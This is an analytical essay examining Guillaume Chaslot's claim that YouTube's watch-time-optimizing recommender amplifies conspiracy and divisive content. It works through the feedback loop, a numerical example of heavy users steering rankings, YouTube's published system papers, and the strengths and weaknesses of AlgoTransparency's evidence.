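# Guillaume Chaslot's argument that engagement-optimizing recommenders amplify harmful content

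## What Chaslot argued

Guillaume Chaslot is a French computer programmer who worked on YouTube's recommender system, which uses viewing history to choose videos for each user. After leaving Google, YouTube's parent company, he became a prominent critic of the system. He argues that an AI system trained to maximize engagement (measurable activity such as clicks, comments and viewing time) learns most from its heaviest users and recommends more of what they watch, which leads creators to make more of it. He concluded that where harmful content produces heavy users, the system will promote that content too much. Chaslot published the argument in Wired in 2019 and summarized it that July in a Twitter thread. He explained much of the reasoning behind the individual steps in talks, interviews and testimony to the UK Parliament.

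Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) report in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* that recommendations account for about 70% of what people watch on YouTube. Since users watch more than a billion hours a day, even a slight bias in the recommendation software would affect many hours of viewing.

Chaslot worked on YouTube's recommendations in 2010 and 2011. By his own account, he started a project there to make them more diverse, but the company shut it down because it did less well on watch time, the total time users spend viewing videos. The web page *An enigmatic algorithm* repeats this account and his statement that Google fired him in 2013 for asking too many questions. A profile in EU DisinfoLab's *The many faces fighting disinformation* says more mildly that he left because he could not convince his colleagues that there was a problem. In 2017 he founded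 AlgoTransparency, a project that collects and publishes YouTube's recommendations. His inside knowledge is therefore of an early version of the system, and he had been observing it from outside for about six years by the time of the Wired essay.

### How a recommender learns from engagement

A recommender works in a cycle that begins with a log of users' behaviour. Laura Edelson, a researcher at New York University, described such logs at a hearing where Chaslot also spoke, transcribed in the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021). She explained that platforms record likes, comments and shares, as well as how fast users scroll and how long they stay with each video.

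A machine-learning model learns from the log to predict how a user will respond to a video. If the platform is optimizing for watch time, the model might estimate how many minutes the user would watch. Training adjusts the model until its estimates are as close as possible to the times in the log. The software then scores many candidate videos for the user and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top of the page of suggestions. The user watches some of them, which adds to the log, and the model trains again on the longer log.

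Any one person has seen only a tiny fraction of the videos on YouTube. The model predicts how that person would respond to the rest by using the behaviour of people with similar histories, a technique known as collaborative filtering, so one viewer's habits affect what other viewers see. Someone who watches for six hours a day adds thirty-six times as much viewing time to the model's data as someone who watches for ten minutes.

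The output of such a system can change even if nobody changes the code. Edelson's team, which monitored political advertising on Facebook, saw this happen in early 2020 as Covid became a partisan issue in the United States. The incoming data changed and, after a delay, so did the algorithm's behaviour. People do choose the objective, which is the quantity the system has to increase. Chaslot told the same hearing that for many years YouTube's objective was watch time.

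### The loop, and the premise about harm

In a February 2019 Twitter thread, which Paste reproduced in *YouTube Is Finally Regulating the Conspiratorial Garbage Their Platform Is Famous For*, Chaslot described his best friend's in-law, whom he called Brian. Brian became depressed after his father died in a motorcycle accident. He turned to conspiracy videos on YouTube, then stopped working and seeing friends. Chaslot wrote that YouTube had designed its AI to increase the time people spend online, and that the AI therefore treated Brian as "a model that should be reproduced".

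By July he had turned this into a general argument about "hyper-engaged" users, people who spend far more time on the platform than most. The July thread describes a four-step loop. Content that these users like gets more views, and the AI then recommends it more. Creators notice what is doing well and make more of it, people spend still more time on it, and the loop starts again.

Nothing in the loop itself concerns harm. If the heaviest users loved chess, YouTube would fill up with chess. Chaslot accepts that long sessions can be good for people, and gave the example of listening to music. To reach a conclusion about harm he added a further premise, about the kinds of content that create heavy users. The whole argument can then run as follows:

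1. Engineers train the recommender to maximize engagement, chiefly watch time.
2. Hyper-engaged users supply much more engagement than their numbers would suggest, so the recommender learns to favour what they like.
3. The content it favours reaches more people and collects more views.
4. Creators see which content collects views and make more of it.
5. The larger supply keeps people watching for longer, and this viewing goes back into the data from which the recommender learns.
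6. Misinformation, rumour and divisive content tend to produce hyper-engaged users.
7. Therefore the recommender will over-promote misinformation, rumour and divisive content.

The conclusion about harm depends on the sixth premise, which must be that harmful content produces heavy users at a higher rate than other content does. Video games and football also have devoted audiences. If they produce heavy users at the same rate as conspiracy theories, the loop amplifies all three equally.

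Chaslot has offered two reasons for thinking that engagement-optimizing recommenders amplify harmful content. In an interview with the data scientist Ben Lorica, he gave the example of a video claiming that the media is lying. He argued that viewers who believe it will stop going to other media and spend that time on YouTube or Facebook instead (highlights in Lorica, *The importance of transparency and user control in machine learning*, 2018). His second reason is that some communities put a lot of effort into their videos. In a late-2019 talk at a technology policy workshop, he said that flat-earthers and opponents of vaccination are very active in this way, so their videos are well made and perform well (Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *Research summary*, 2020).

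Chaslot gives two main examples. In the first, YouTube recommended videos of children to a network of paedophiles. He told the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill that these users spent a lot of time on the platform, so the algorithm was pushing to show as much of this content as possible. A recommender whose objective counts only minutes has no basis for treating those minutes differently from time spent on cookery videos. The second example is political. Chaslot says partisans are hyper-active users, and if they are much more active than people with moderate views, their tastes will carry more weight in the log.

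The paedophiles came to YouTube with their interest already formed, and so, presumably, did many of the partisans. These two examples therefore support the idea that a small group of heavy users can shift a recommender towards what they like, more than the idea that harmful content turns ordinary viewers into heavy users, which Brian's case illustrates. The argument can rest on either idea, but each needs different evidence. Counting who watches what is enough for the first, while the second requires following people over time.

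### A simpler version without heavy users

Chaslot has often made a shorter argument that leaves out hyper-engaged users. He told Lorica in April 2018 that any content that is good at holding attention will do well under a watch-time objective, and that extreme content is good at holding attention. The Center for Humane Technology made a similar argument in its published description of a July 2019 podcast episode, *Down the Rabbit Hole by Design*: advertising pays for YouTube, so its priority is to keep people looking at the screen whatever the content, and this breeds outrage and conspiracy theories. Faddoul and colleagues also argued in their 2020 paper that conspiracy theories are novel and provoking and tend to get more engagement than average, so recommendation algorithms are "vulnerable to sparking a reinforcing feedback loop".

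This version is easier to support because it requires only that harmful videos hold the average viewer longer. Whether heavy users have a disproportionate influence on training is a separate technical question, and this version could be true even if they don't. But it omits the most distinctive part of Chaslot's argument, that a minority can shape what everybody else sees.

YouTube has disputed both versions. Its chief product officer at the time, Neal Mohan, denied that extreme content drives more engagement. The company has also said that watch time is not its only metric, and that its recommendations cover a range of opinions from which users can choose. Faddoul and colleagues replied that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had acknowledged that extreme content is more engaging. They added that YouTube had not fully explained its other metrics or how it weighs them, and that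 people prefer to engage with whatever fits their existing views.

The point about undisclosed metrics is strong because outsiders cannot check an undisclosed objective. The appeal to Zuckerberg is weaker because he was describing Facebook, not YouTube. Edelson's finding that misinformation in US news was six times as engaging as factual content also comes from Facebook, where engagement means something other than minutes of video watched. A Google spokesperson said the company's own studies showed people engaging more with quality content, according to TNW's *‘YouTube recommendations are toxic,’ says dev who worked on the algorithm* (2019). Chaslot replied that his own experience inclined him to believe Zuckerberg.

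### Radicalization and intent

One claim often made alongside Chaslot's is that YouTube radicalizes individual viewers by nudging them, step by step, towards more extreme videos. The communications researcher Zeynep Tufekci made this claim in The New York Times in March 2018 after an informal experiment, which Morris (2018) described in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*. In *All YouTube, Not Just the Algorithm, is a Far-Right Propaganda Machine*, Lewis (2020) credited Tufekci with the theory and Chaslot with corroborating it.

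Chaslot is partly responsible for the confusion, because he also makes the radicalization claim. He told the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill that YouTube's algorithm looks for the "rabbit hole that is closest to your interests" and pushes people towards more extreme channels, even if that only means Fox News or MSNBC in place of CNN. But the feedback loop concerns the total amount of a given kind of content that the platform shows and that creators produce. The loop could be strong without changing any viewer's opinions, because people who already believed in a flat earth would simply get more videos about it from more creators. A viewer could also drift towards extremes on a platform where heavy users had no more influence than anyone else. Studies of radicalization therefore only partly test the feedback loop.

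Chaslot described the harm as a by-product of YouTube's effort to keep people online, not as something its engineers intended. Paste introduced the story of Brian by describing the algorithm as specifically designed to radicalize people, but Chaslot wrote in that thread that he and his colleagues had designed it to increase time online, because more time means more advertising. He was less careful in June 2019, when he told TNW that "Recommendations were designed to waste your time," though even this describes an intention to capture time rather than to spread falsehoods. When a member of the parliamentary committee asked whether the problem was a by-product of the algorithms or part of the business model, he answered that it was a by-product of both.

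Chaslot blames YouTube for how it responded to warnings. He told Lorica that when the system showed violent videos, the team blamed the users and called the algorithm a mirror of society. In his 2019 workshop talk, he recalled that when he raised his concerns, colleagues had little incentive to act because they feared watch time would fall. On his account, YouTube neglected a side effect that it had reason to know about.

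### What he proposed

Chaslot's first remedy is to bring the recommender's objective closer to what users want. In the workshop talk he compared YouTube to a self-driving car that shows advertisements to its passengers. Software built to maximize time spent with the advertisements would favour long routes and traffic jams, which software built to reach the destination quickly and safely would avoid. He suggested to Lorica that YouTube's system could maximize likes and dislikes, or ask people whether a video had helped them in their lives. He has also described algorithms that "zoom out" from a topic and lead the viewer to something new. In TNW's *Algorithm researcher says ‘lying on YouTube is still a profitable business’* (2020), he told readers that he had built one at Google and that such algorithms are easy to make but produce less watch time.

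Chaslot has sometimes understated what YouTube was already doing. In April 2018 he said that the company did not even try other objectives, but YouTube (2019) said it had started using likes, dislikes, surveys and "time well spent" a few years earlier. Fortune (2019) reported that the company had also introduced an internal measure called "quality watch time", meant to identify content that did something more constructive than hold attention, and was still deciding how it would work. YouTube did not disclose how much weight it gave any of these signals relative to viewing time.

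One system at the company maximizes engagement while another enforces the rules, so creators can profit by making videos that come as close as possible to breaking the rules without doing so. Chaslot also proposed having a single system optimize for both, using signals such as the reasons users give when they report a video. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute noted, however, that asking users for explicit feedback interrupts their viewing.

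In January 2019, YouTube announced a separate algorithm to find conspiracy videos and keep the recommender from suggesting them (Hale, 2019, *Former Algorithm Engineer Guillaume Chaslot Calls YouTube’s Decision To Stop Recommending Conspiracy*). Chaslot called the decision "a historic victory", and in March 2020 he credited YouTube's changes with keeping most English-language false news about the coronavirus out of circulation. He also pointed to a man in France whose claim that the virus was man-made had drawn nearly a million views in a few days. A filter like this blocks the content it recognizes, but creators still have an incentive to produce the content it misses.

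His second remedy is transparency, more about the recommender's results than its code. He told the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill that YouTube already tells channel owners how often it has recommended their videos, so it could give the public or a regulator the same figures by channel and by topic. He particularly wanted the figures for videos that YouTube later removes. These videos make up 0.17% of viewing, which he said was a billion hours a year, although 0.17% of a billion hours a day is about 620 million hours a year. He also wants companies to disclose their objectives. But he warned the committee against demanding all of a company's internal research, because a company that had to report everything it found would have a reason not to do the research.

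The third remedy is a special legal status for algorithmic curators that would make platforms responsible for what they promote, not only for what they host. A 1996 US law shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Chaslot considers its protection of recommended videos a loophole because, he says, recommendations did not exist when the law was passed. Researchers had in fact built recommender systems by the early 1990s, though the law does predate YouTube, which started in 2005. Chaslot told TNW that anyone who promotes a person a billion times should be responsible as a publisher. He proposed to the UK committee that fines depend on how many views a harmful video received through recommendations, not on how long it stayed online. A video can collect millions of views in a day if the algorithm promotes it. He also thought it better for free speech to stop recommending a video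 than to delete it, and feared that excessive penalties would lead companies to delete too much.

European Union law now covers part of this programme. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions. The largest platforms must also offer a version that does not rely on profiling the user, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks that their recommenders create. The Act does not prescribe what recommenders should optimize for or give algorithmic curators their own legal status. In September 2025, a French parliamentary inquiry into TikTok went further and called for a change in the legal status of platforms, greater transparency in algorithms, and a duty of "algorithmic pluralism" modelled on the principle of pluralism in the media (Blocman, 2025, *Report of the parliamentary committee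 of enquiry into the psychological effects*).

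## Whether heavy users can steer a recommender

Chaslot claims that a few very active users can start the loop by changing what a recommender shows everyone else. Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen and what would prevent it.

### A worked example

Suppose a platform has 100 users, 90 casual and 10 heavy, and gives each of them the same number of recommendations. When it recommends an ordinary video, casual users watch for an average of 6 minutes and heavy users for 10. When it recommends a conspiracy video, casual users watch for an average of 4 minutes and heavy users for 40.

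Averaged over all 100 users, recommending an ordinary video leads to 6.4 minutes of viewing, and recommending a conspiracy video leads to 7.6. Suppose conspiracy videos start with 10% of recommendations. In each round, the system multiplies each type's share by its average minutes, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The ratio of conspiracy to ordinary recommendations grows by a factor of 7.6/6.4, or about 1.19, every round. After ten rounds, conspiracy videos have about 38% of recommendations, and after thirteen they have more than half, although 90% of users prefer ordinary videos.

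The minority prevails because its preference is much stronger. If the platform swaps one ordinary video for a conspiracy video on everybody's page, it loses 2 minutes of viewing from each casual user, or 180 in all, and gains 30 from each heavy user, or 300 in all. With six heavy users per hundred instead of ten, the losses would outweigh the gains and conspiracy videos would decline. They would also decline if the heavy users watched every video for 40 minutes, because heavy users can steer the recommender only by watching one kind of video for much longer than the other.

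If the system instead counts each user equally, by converting minutes into shares of that user's total, a casual user's 6 minutes of ordinary content and 4 of conspiracy content become 0.6 and 0.4. A heavy user's 10 and 40 become 0.2 and 0.8. The averages are then 0.56 for ordinary content and 0.44 for conspiracy content, so the loop favors ordinary content.

Personalization, which fits recommendations to each user's history, also changes the result. If the system goes back to counting minutes but keeps separate averages for casual and heavy users, casual users drift back to ordinary videos, while heavy users soon get almost nothing but conspiracy videos.

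| How the system learns | Conspiracy share of recommendations after ten rounds | Conspiracy share of viewing time after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One average for everybody, counting minutes | 38% | 42% |
| One average for everybody, counting users equally | 1% | 1% |
| Separate averages for casual and heavy users, counting minutes | 10% overall (0.2% for casual users, nearly 100% for heavy users) | 43% |

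Conspiracy videos made up about 12% of viewing time at the start. Personalization protects the casual users, but conspiracy videos still get as much of the platform's total viewing time as they did without it, because the heavy users now watch little else. This matters for creators, who care about how much people watch, not how many would have preferred something else.

Heavy users can change what everybody sees only if three conditions hold. The system has to give more weight to people who watch more, what it learns from them has to carry over to other people, and heavy users' preference has to be strong enough to outweigh the majority's. Whether YouTube's system meets the first two conditions depends on its design, about which its engineers have published a fair amount.

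### What YouTube's engineers have published

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a system in which candidate generation picks a few hundred videos from the whole catalogue and ranking puts them in order. To stop a small group of highly active users from dominating the training of the candidate network, Covington and colleagues took a fixed number of examples from each user, "effectively weighting our users equally in the loss function". The network also treated each completed viewing as one positive example, whatever its length. At this stage, therefore, heavy users gained no extra influence from watching more videos or longer ones.

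The ranking network, by contrast, learned from impressions, each of which is one display of a video to one user. Ignored impressions had a weight of 1, and clicked impressions had a weight equal to the time the user then spent watching. If users click *k* of *N* impressions and watch for times *T*₁ to *T*ₖ, the network learns odds of (*T*₁ + … + *T*ₖ)/(*N* − *k*), which is close to the average viewing time per impression when clicks are rare. A 40-minute viewing therefore adds ten times as much to the sum as a 4-minute one.

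A fixed number of examples per user would not have changed this. Nor would it change the worked example, where everybody already gets the same number of recommendations and heavy users have more influence only because they watch for more minutes. The 2016 design thus blocked the influence of heavy users when the system chose candidates, but they could still influence how it ranked them.

How far that influence reached other people depended on personalization. The ranking network used each user's own history with a channel and a topic to predict how long that person would watch. For someone with a long history, this is close to the version of the example with separate averages. New users had no history, so the candidate network relied on features such as region and device, and chose videos for them based on other people's behaviour.

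Three years later, Zhao, Hong and other Google engineers described a feedback loop in YouTube's recommender in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019). A user may click a video only because the system put it at the top of the list, and a model that learns from that click will favour the video again. The engineers tried to break this loop by adding a small side network that estimated how much of a click was due to the video's position. YouTube used the side network in training and left the position out when making real recommendations. In a live test, the correction raised engagement by 0.24%.

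This loop can entrench any video the system happens to rank highly, no matter who watches it. Correcting for position weakens one link between what a recommender shows and what it later learns, but it leaves a heavy user's 40 minutes of watch time unchanged. Zhao and colleagues wrote that training data contain many other biases, some possibly unknown, and that finding and removing them automatically remained an unsolved problem.

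By then the ranking system made separate predictions for engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and for satisfaction, such as likes, dismissals and ratings. It multiplied these predictions together using weights that engineers set by hand. If conspiracy videos hold heavy users for a long time but get poor ratings, a large weight on satisfaction could cancel the videos' advantage. If heavy users also like what they watch, the same weight would increase that advantage. Because the weights are undisclosed, outsiders cannot tell which effect was stronger.

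Both papers describe older systems. YouTube still used a ranking model with several objectives in 2023, when *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems* (Gilmer, Wei and colleagues) described ways to stop its training from breaking down. Candidate generation has changed more. In *PLUM*, He, Heldt and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's Gemini language model to predict which video a user will watch next, and YouTube now uses the adapted model to find candidates for long videos and Shorts.

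PLUM learns from clicks, which the system samples according to a handcrafted reward for each one. Every sampled click has equal weight in training, whereas the 2016 network gave equal weight to every user. Someone who clicks a hundred times a day therefore has more chances of being sampled than someone who clicks twice, unless YouTube limits the number of examples per user. The PLUM paper does not mention such a limit, though YouTube may well have one.

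In their results, PLUM's long-video recommendations led to about as many minutes of viewing per recommendation as the older model's. People watched for 28% less time per view but were 42% more likely to click (0.72 × 1.42 ≈ 1.02). The shorter views alone are therefore not good evidence that YouTube had stopped trying to increase viewing time.

PLUM also spreads recommendations over more videos. The set of videos that makes up 95% of its recommendations is 2.6 times as large as the older model's for long videos and 13 times as large for Shorts. A system that can match niche videos to the people who want them gains less from showing a heavy user's favourites to everybody. It may also be better at finding similar videos for the heavy user.

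In a September 2026 interview on a channel that YouTube runs for creators, Todd Beaupré, the company's senior director of growth and discovery, said that each viewer gets a different ranking. He said that no single measure decides it, and that the weight of each signal varies between people and over time for the same person. "We don't want to just assume that all time is valuable," he said, according to PPC Land's *subscribers skip 90 of uploads in their feed youtube director says* (2026). If this is accurate, YouTube is much closer to the version of the example with separate averages than to the one with a single average. But the interviewer was a YouTube employee, and PPC Land pointed out that the company released no data to support Beaupré's claims.

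### Why creators may still follow the heavy users

Even if a recommender gave every user equal weight in training, part of Chaslot's loop would remain, because creators respond to their audience figures and income. Digiday's *Creators are making longer videos to cater to the YouTube algorithm* reported that YouTube stars were making longer videos to suit an algorithm they believed favoured watch time, and to fit in more advertisements. This is good evidence that creators adapt to what they think the system rewards, but it concerns only video length, and changing a channel's subject is a bigger step than making longer videos.

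YouTube's payment rules also make a small, devoted audience valuable to a creator, even if the recommender never shows the videos to anyone else. The threshold for a new channel to earn advertising revenue will double in February 2027, to 8,000 qualified hours of viewing or 20 million qualified views of Shorts. With the viewing times from the worked example, a channel would reach 8,000 hours after 12,000 viewings by heavy users who each watch a conspiracy video for 40 minutes, but would need 80,000 viewings by casual users who each watch an ordinary video for 6 minutes.

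The incentive is limited because ten heavy users can watch only so many hours a day, and each creator gets less of that time as more compete for it. If the recommender does not spread the videos to new people, supply should grow until it meets existing demand, then stop. Chaslot's loop works only if the extra videos lead existing fans to watch more or turn other people into fans.

### Loops inside a single user

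A separate mathematical literature examines whether repeated recommendations can turn an ordinary viewer into a fan. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, by Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind (2019), represents a user's interest in an item as a number that can change each time the system shows the item. The interest is weakly degenerate if, over time, it strays further from its starting point than any fixed limit, even if it sometimes returns. It is strongly degenerate if it moves away without limit and stays away.

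Jiang and colleagues proved that when a system shows the same item forever, weak degeneracy requires only a technical condition and a threshold level of interest. Above the threshold, another showing always has a chance of raising interest, and below it, another showing always has a chance of lowering interest. Strong degeneracy follows if, in addition, no single showing can change interest by more than a fixed amount, and very high or very low interest tends to become more extreme at a steady minimum rate.

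A simpler version of the model shows what the result depends on. Let interest at time *t* be μₜ, and suppose that

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + *k*)μₜ + *b*.

If *k* is greater than zero, interest grows exponentially unless it starts exactly at its balance point. If *k* is between −2 and 0, as it might be for a viewer who tires of a subject, interest settles at −*b*/*k* however often the system shows the item. The mathematics does not show which kind of viewer is more common, or whether *k* is higher for conspiracy theories than for chess.

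The team also simulated a user who chose from 100 items, five at a time, over 5,000 steps. Clicking on an item moved the user's interest in it by a small amount, and ignoring a recommendation moved it the same amount in the opposite direction. Every algorithm except random selection quickly narrowed its recommendations to the five items that clicks reinforced most. Random selection also pushed interests towards extremes, but much more slowly. The best remedies were to keep recommending some items at random and to add new items at a steady rate, so that no item had to appear very often.

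YouTube's constant supply of new videos does not necessarily provide the second remedy, because the items in the model can also be whole categories. If a viewer is becoming interested in flat-earth theory rather than in one particular video about it, adding new flat-earth videos does not slow the process.

*Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube* (2023) describes a similar loop, in which a user's chance of getting a type of video is proportional to the number of videos of that type already in their history. Both models could explain what happened to Brian, the man in Chaslot's story who gave up work and friends for conspiracy videos. But each model follows one person's history at a time, so it can't show how Brian's viewing would affect anyone else. Jiang and colleagues left the question of how users influence one another to future work.

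### When active users share a ranking with others

Other researchers have modelled that influence directly. Papakyriakopoulos, Serrano and Hegelich (2020), in *Political communication on social media*, trained recommenders on simulated political networks and found that the recommendations changed depending on whether training accounted for hyperactive users. They could also manipulate the recommendations by placing such users strategically in the network. Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi (2023), in *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?*, modelled a Twitter-like network using the tweets of political activists. In their simulations, a recommender that maximized engagement concentrated influence among the most toxic users. Both results show that the mechanism works in plausible models of social networks, where users gain influence more by posting, commenting and sharing than by hours of silent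 viewing.

D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2025) reported the closest experimental test with people in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. They assumed that people click more on items near the top of a list and prefer news that matches their politics, that people with extreme views are more likely to like or share what they read, and that the platform ranks items by popularity.

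In the model, a click adds 1 point to an article's popularity, or 1 + η points if the reader also likes or shares the article, where η is the reward for active engagement. The platform sorts readers into left, centre and right, and keeps a separate popularity score for each article in each group. The article gets full points in the reader's own group and the same points multiplied by (1 − λ) in the other two. Everybody sees the same ranking when λ is 0, and each group's ranking depends only on its own members when λ is 1.

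The team first tested the assumptions about readers on 432 Americans. Each saw ten articles about the same event in random order, clicked one, and reported whether they would like or share it. They repeated this for four topics. An article was about 9% more likely to get a click than the one just below it. Readers on the extreme left said they would like or share about 50% of the articles they clicked, and those on the extreme right about 47%, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

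Another 1,534 people used rankings that changed in response to earlier participants. Some rankings counted only clicks and were the same for everybody (λ = 0, η = 0). Others were fully personalized by group and counted a click followed by a like or share as 101 ordinary clicks (λ = 1, η = 100). In the personalized version, left- and right-leaning readers clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist news. Extreme-right articles rose from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2 in the list that right-leaning readers saw.

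This supports the idea that a more active minority can push its favourites up a list that other people use, but it is weaker evidence for Chaslot's version. Every participant clicked exactly one article per topic, so nobody could gain influence by spending hours on the platform, and participants only said what they would like or share. D'Ignazi and colleagues also changed personalization and the engagement reward together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. They did not measure whether anybody's opinions changed.

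They did separate the two effects in simulations, where personalization alone increased extremism and polarization, generally by more than the engagement reward did. In the worked example, personalization protected the casual users because casual and heavy users have separate averages. In the news experiment, however, moderate and extreme readers on the same side share a ranking, and personalization removes the clicks of centrists and opponents that would otherwise have balanced it. The extreme readers in each group are also the most active, so they strongly influence what moderate readers on their side see.

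The same thing happens in the worked example if the system sorts users crudely. Suppose it groups ten of the casual users with the ten heavy users, perhaps because they once watched similar videos. In that group, an ordinary recommendation averages 8 minutes and a conspiracy recommendation averages 22. Conspiracy videos go from 10% to about 70% of the group's recommendations in three rounds, even though half the group would rather watch something else. The other 80 casual users go back to ordinary videos as before.

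Personalization can therefore protect most users from the influence of a minority of heavy users while exposing the people who most resemble that minority. YouTube's PLUM model takes in roughly the last hundred videos a user watched, so it sorts people far more finely than a system with three political groups. A hundred varied videos give the model plenty of evidence to distinguish a user from a conspiracy enthusiast, but it has much less evidence for someone who has just joined and watched two videos about the moon landing.

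## The evidence Chaslot offered

Chaslot gathered most of his evidence by recording what YouTube recommends to a viewer it knows nothing about. He began in 2016 with a program that imitates such a viewer and later published its results through AlgoTransparency. In 2020, he and two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published a larger study that followed recommendations from news and information channels for more than a year.

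### How AlgoTransparency works

The program searches YouTube for a term, such as a candidate's name, and opens some of the results. It then opens some of the videos in the "up next" list beside each one, then some of the suggestions beside those, and so on. AlgoTransparency tells readers they can check the method by hand if they search for a candidate and then click the first recommended video six times in a row. The program does this many times and averages the results.

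Anyone running the published code can choose how many search results to start from, how many suggestions to follow from each video and how many layers to go through. The instructions, which the GitHub account pnbt published as *Exploring YouTube recommendations*, include an example command that sets all three to four. If no video came up twice, four search results would lead to 16 suggestions in the first layer, 64 in the second, 256 in the third and 1,024 in the fourth. The program then lists the 50 videos that came up most often. Three quarters of the suggestions come from the last layer, so the list mostly reflects where a long chain of recommendations leads, not what YouTube shows beside the first video.

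A high count means that many videos in the crawl led to the same one. It doesn't mean that many people saw the recommendation, let alone watched the video.

YouTube says it fills the "up next" panel with videos related to the current one and others it thinks the viewer may like. Chaslot used an account with no viewing history, which removes most of the second kind, so his results describe YouTube's default recommendations. Megan Brown, a researcher at New York University, said in The Markup's *Investigating YouTube's Ideological "Rabbit Hole"* (2022) that bots can reveal something about these defaults but that people don't encounter recommendations this way in daily life. The Illinois News Bureau reported that when researchers compared clean browsers with real users on vaccine videos, the clean browsers drifted towards irrelevant suggestions while the real users saw slightly more pro-vaccine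 content. In *Technologically scaffolded atypical cognition*, Alfano, Ebrahimi Fard and colleagues used a modified version of Chaslot's tool to follow recommendations five layers deep, but left open whether real users take such paths.

Chaslot picked the search terms by hand, according to MIT Technology Review, and reported that "some phrases" led towards conspiracy theories. Search terms chosen because they seem likely to produce harmful recommendations can show that such recommendations exist, but not how common they are across YouTube.

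### The 2016 election

Chaslot's best-known result concerns the 2016 US presidential election. On the eve of the vote, he searched for "Trump" and for "Clinton" and collected the recommendations that followed. More than 80% of the recommended videos favoured Trump, whichever name he had searched for. The Markup quotes this figure from the post he published a few weeks later, where he also described a large proportion of the recommendations as "divisive and fake news".

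By the time the Guardian reported on his work in February 2018, he had also run the program on elections in France, Britain and Germany, on global warming and on mass shootings. According to the newspaper's summary, quoted by the Daily Dot, each study found something different, but together they suggested that YouTube systematically amplified divisive, sensational and conspiratorial videos. Google said it strongly disagreed with the research.

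The 80% figure lacks a baseline. If four in five of the election videos on YouTube favoured Trump, a recommender choosing among them at random would produce the same figure. To show amplification, Chaslot needed to know what share of the available videos favoured Trump, or what share of viewing they received without recommendations. The agreement between the two searches is also less striking because videos about either candidate were often about the contest between them, so chains that began with different names could soon reach the same popular videos.

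### Climate change and the flat earth

In 2017 Chaslot did use a baseline. He took the first twenty videos that YouTube recommended after a search and compared them with the results of the same search on Google and on YouTube itself. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Youtube and alternative facts*, a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, gives some of the numbers:

| Topic | Recommended videos promoting the false claim | Google results promoting it |
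|---|---|---|
| Climate change is a hoax | 70% | 25% of the first twenty |
| The earth is flat | 90% | Not given |

Each list had twenty items, so the climate figures amount to 14 videos and 5 web pages. The gap is large, though a difference of one item would change either percentage by five points.

Google is an imperfect comparison because it mostly returns web pages. Universities, newspapers and government agencies produce many more web pages than videos about the climate, so YouTube's recommender had a worse selection to choose from. YouTube's own search results are a better baseline because they draw on the same videos. *How YouTube incentivises the creation and spread of conspiracy content* (Jazwinska, 2019) reports that Chaslot found more misleading content on YouTube than on Google, particularly in the recommendations. This suggests that the recommender promoted more misleading content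 than the supply of videos alone would explain, but Jazwinska gives no figures for the difference.

The flat-earth result is the more dramatic of the two but probably less informative. Jazwinska describes what Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft Bing called "data voids", search terms for which little good material exists. Whether the earth is flat or round is a plausible example, because people who accept that it is round seldom make videos to prove it. A recommender that looked for more videos on the same subject would find mostly flat-earth videos, whatever it was optimized for.

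In April 2018, a YouTube spokeswoman responded to questions about Chaslot's work by telling MIT Technology Review that the system had "changed substantially" since he worked there five years earlier. She said it now considered how satisfied viewers were as well as how long they watched. This is a fair response to claims based on his memory of the code, but it doesn't address the evidence from his crawls, which recorded the recommendations YouTube was making in 2016 and 2017.

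In November 2018 Chaslot wrote on Twitter that the algorithm he had helped to build still recommended the flat-earth theory "by the *hundreds of millions*". TechnoLlama's *The disinformation factory or why YouTube loves the flat earth* reproduces the post. The number must be an estimate, because YouTube did not publish how often it recommended a video. Seven months earlier, Chaslot himself had stressed how hard it was to infer this from view counts. He told MIT Technology Review that if a video has 2.5 million views, YouTube might have recommended it 50 million times, or 500,000 times with people sharing it themselves after that.

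Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show what share of YouTube's recommendations were for flat-earth videos. YouTube had more than a billion users, so showing each of them a single list of twenty suggestions would make more than 20 billion recommendations. Hundreds of millions of flat-earth recommendations over several years could do real damage and still be a tiny share of the total.

Chaslot was responding to interviews at a flat-earth convention, where many people said that YouTube had helped to persuade them. One said the videos "came on autoplay", months after he had watched the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones. These accounts show that YouTube can lead people to believe the earth is flat, but not how often it does, because a reporter at the convention meets the people who were persuaded and not those who saw the same videos and weren't. Chaslot also pointed out that flat-earth videos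 lacked the information boxes YouTube had introduced that year for conspiracy videos. Tubefilter opened several flat-earth videos in an anonymous browser window and found no boxes either.

### The Mueller report and the dispute over method

AlgoTransparency later switched from searches to channels. It looked at recommendations across many channels and counted how many channels led to each video, which removed the problem of hand-picked search terms. When the US government released Robert Mueller's report on Russian interference and the Trump campaign in 2019, the analysis of the report recommended from the most channels came from RT, a Russian state broadcaster.

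Other videos about the report were recommended more often overall, but RT's stood out for the number of channels involved. The recommendations for RT's video lasted two days, and it had relatively few views. "The weird thing is that nobody really understands why this happened," Chaslot told TNW.

His puzzlement is reasonable, because the episode fits his theory poorly. A video with few views has had little chance to accumulate watch time, so it isn't an obvious choice for a system that rewards watch time. Perhaps the few people who watched it stayed to the end, or perhaps YouTube was testing a new video on a broad audience. The crawl recorded only the recommendations, so its data are consistent with both explanations.

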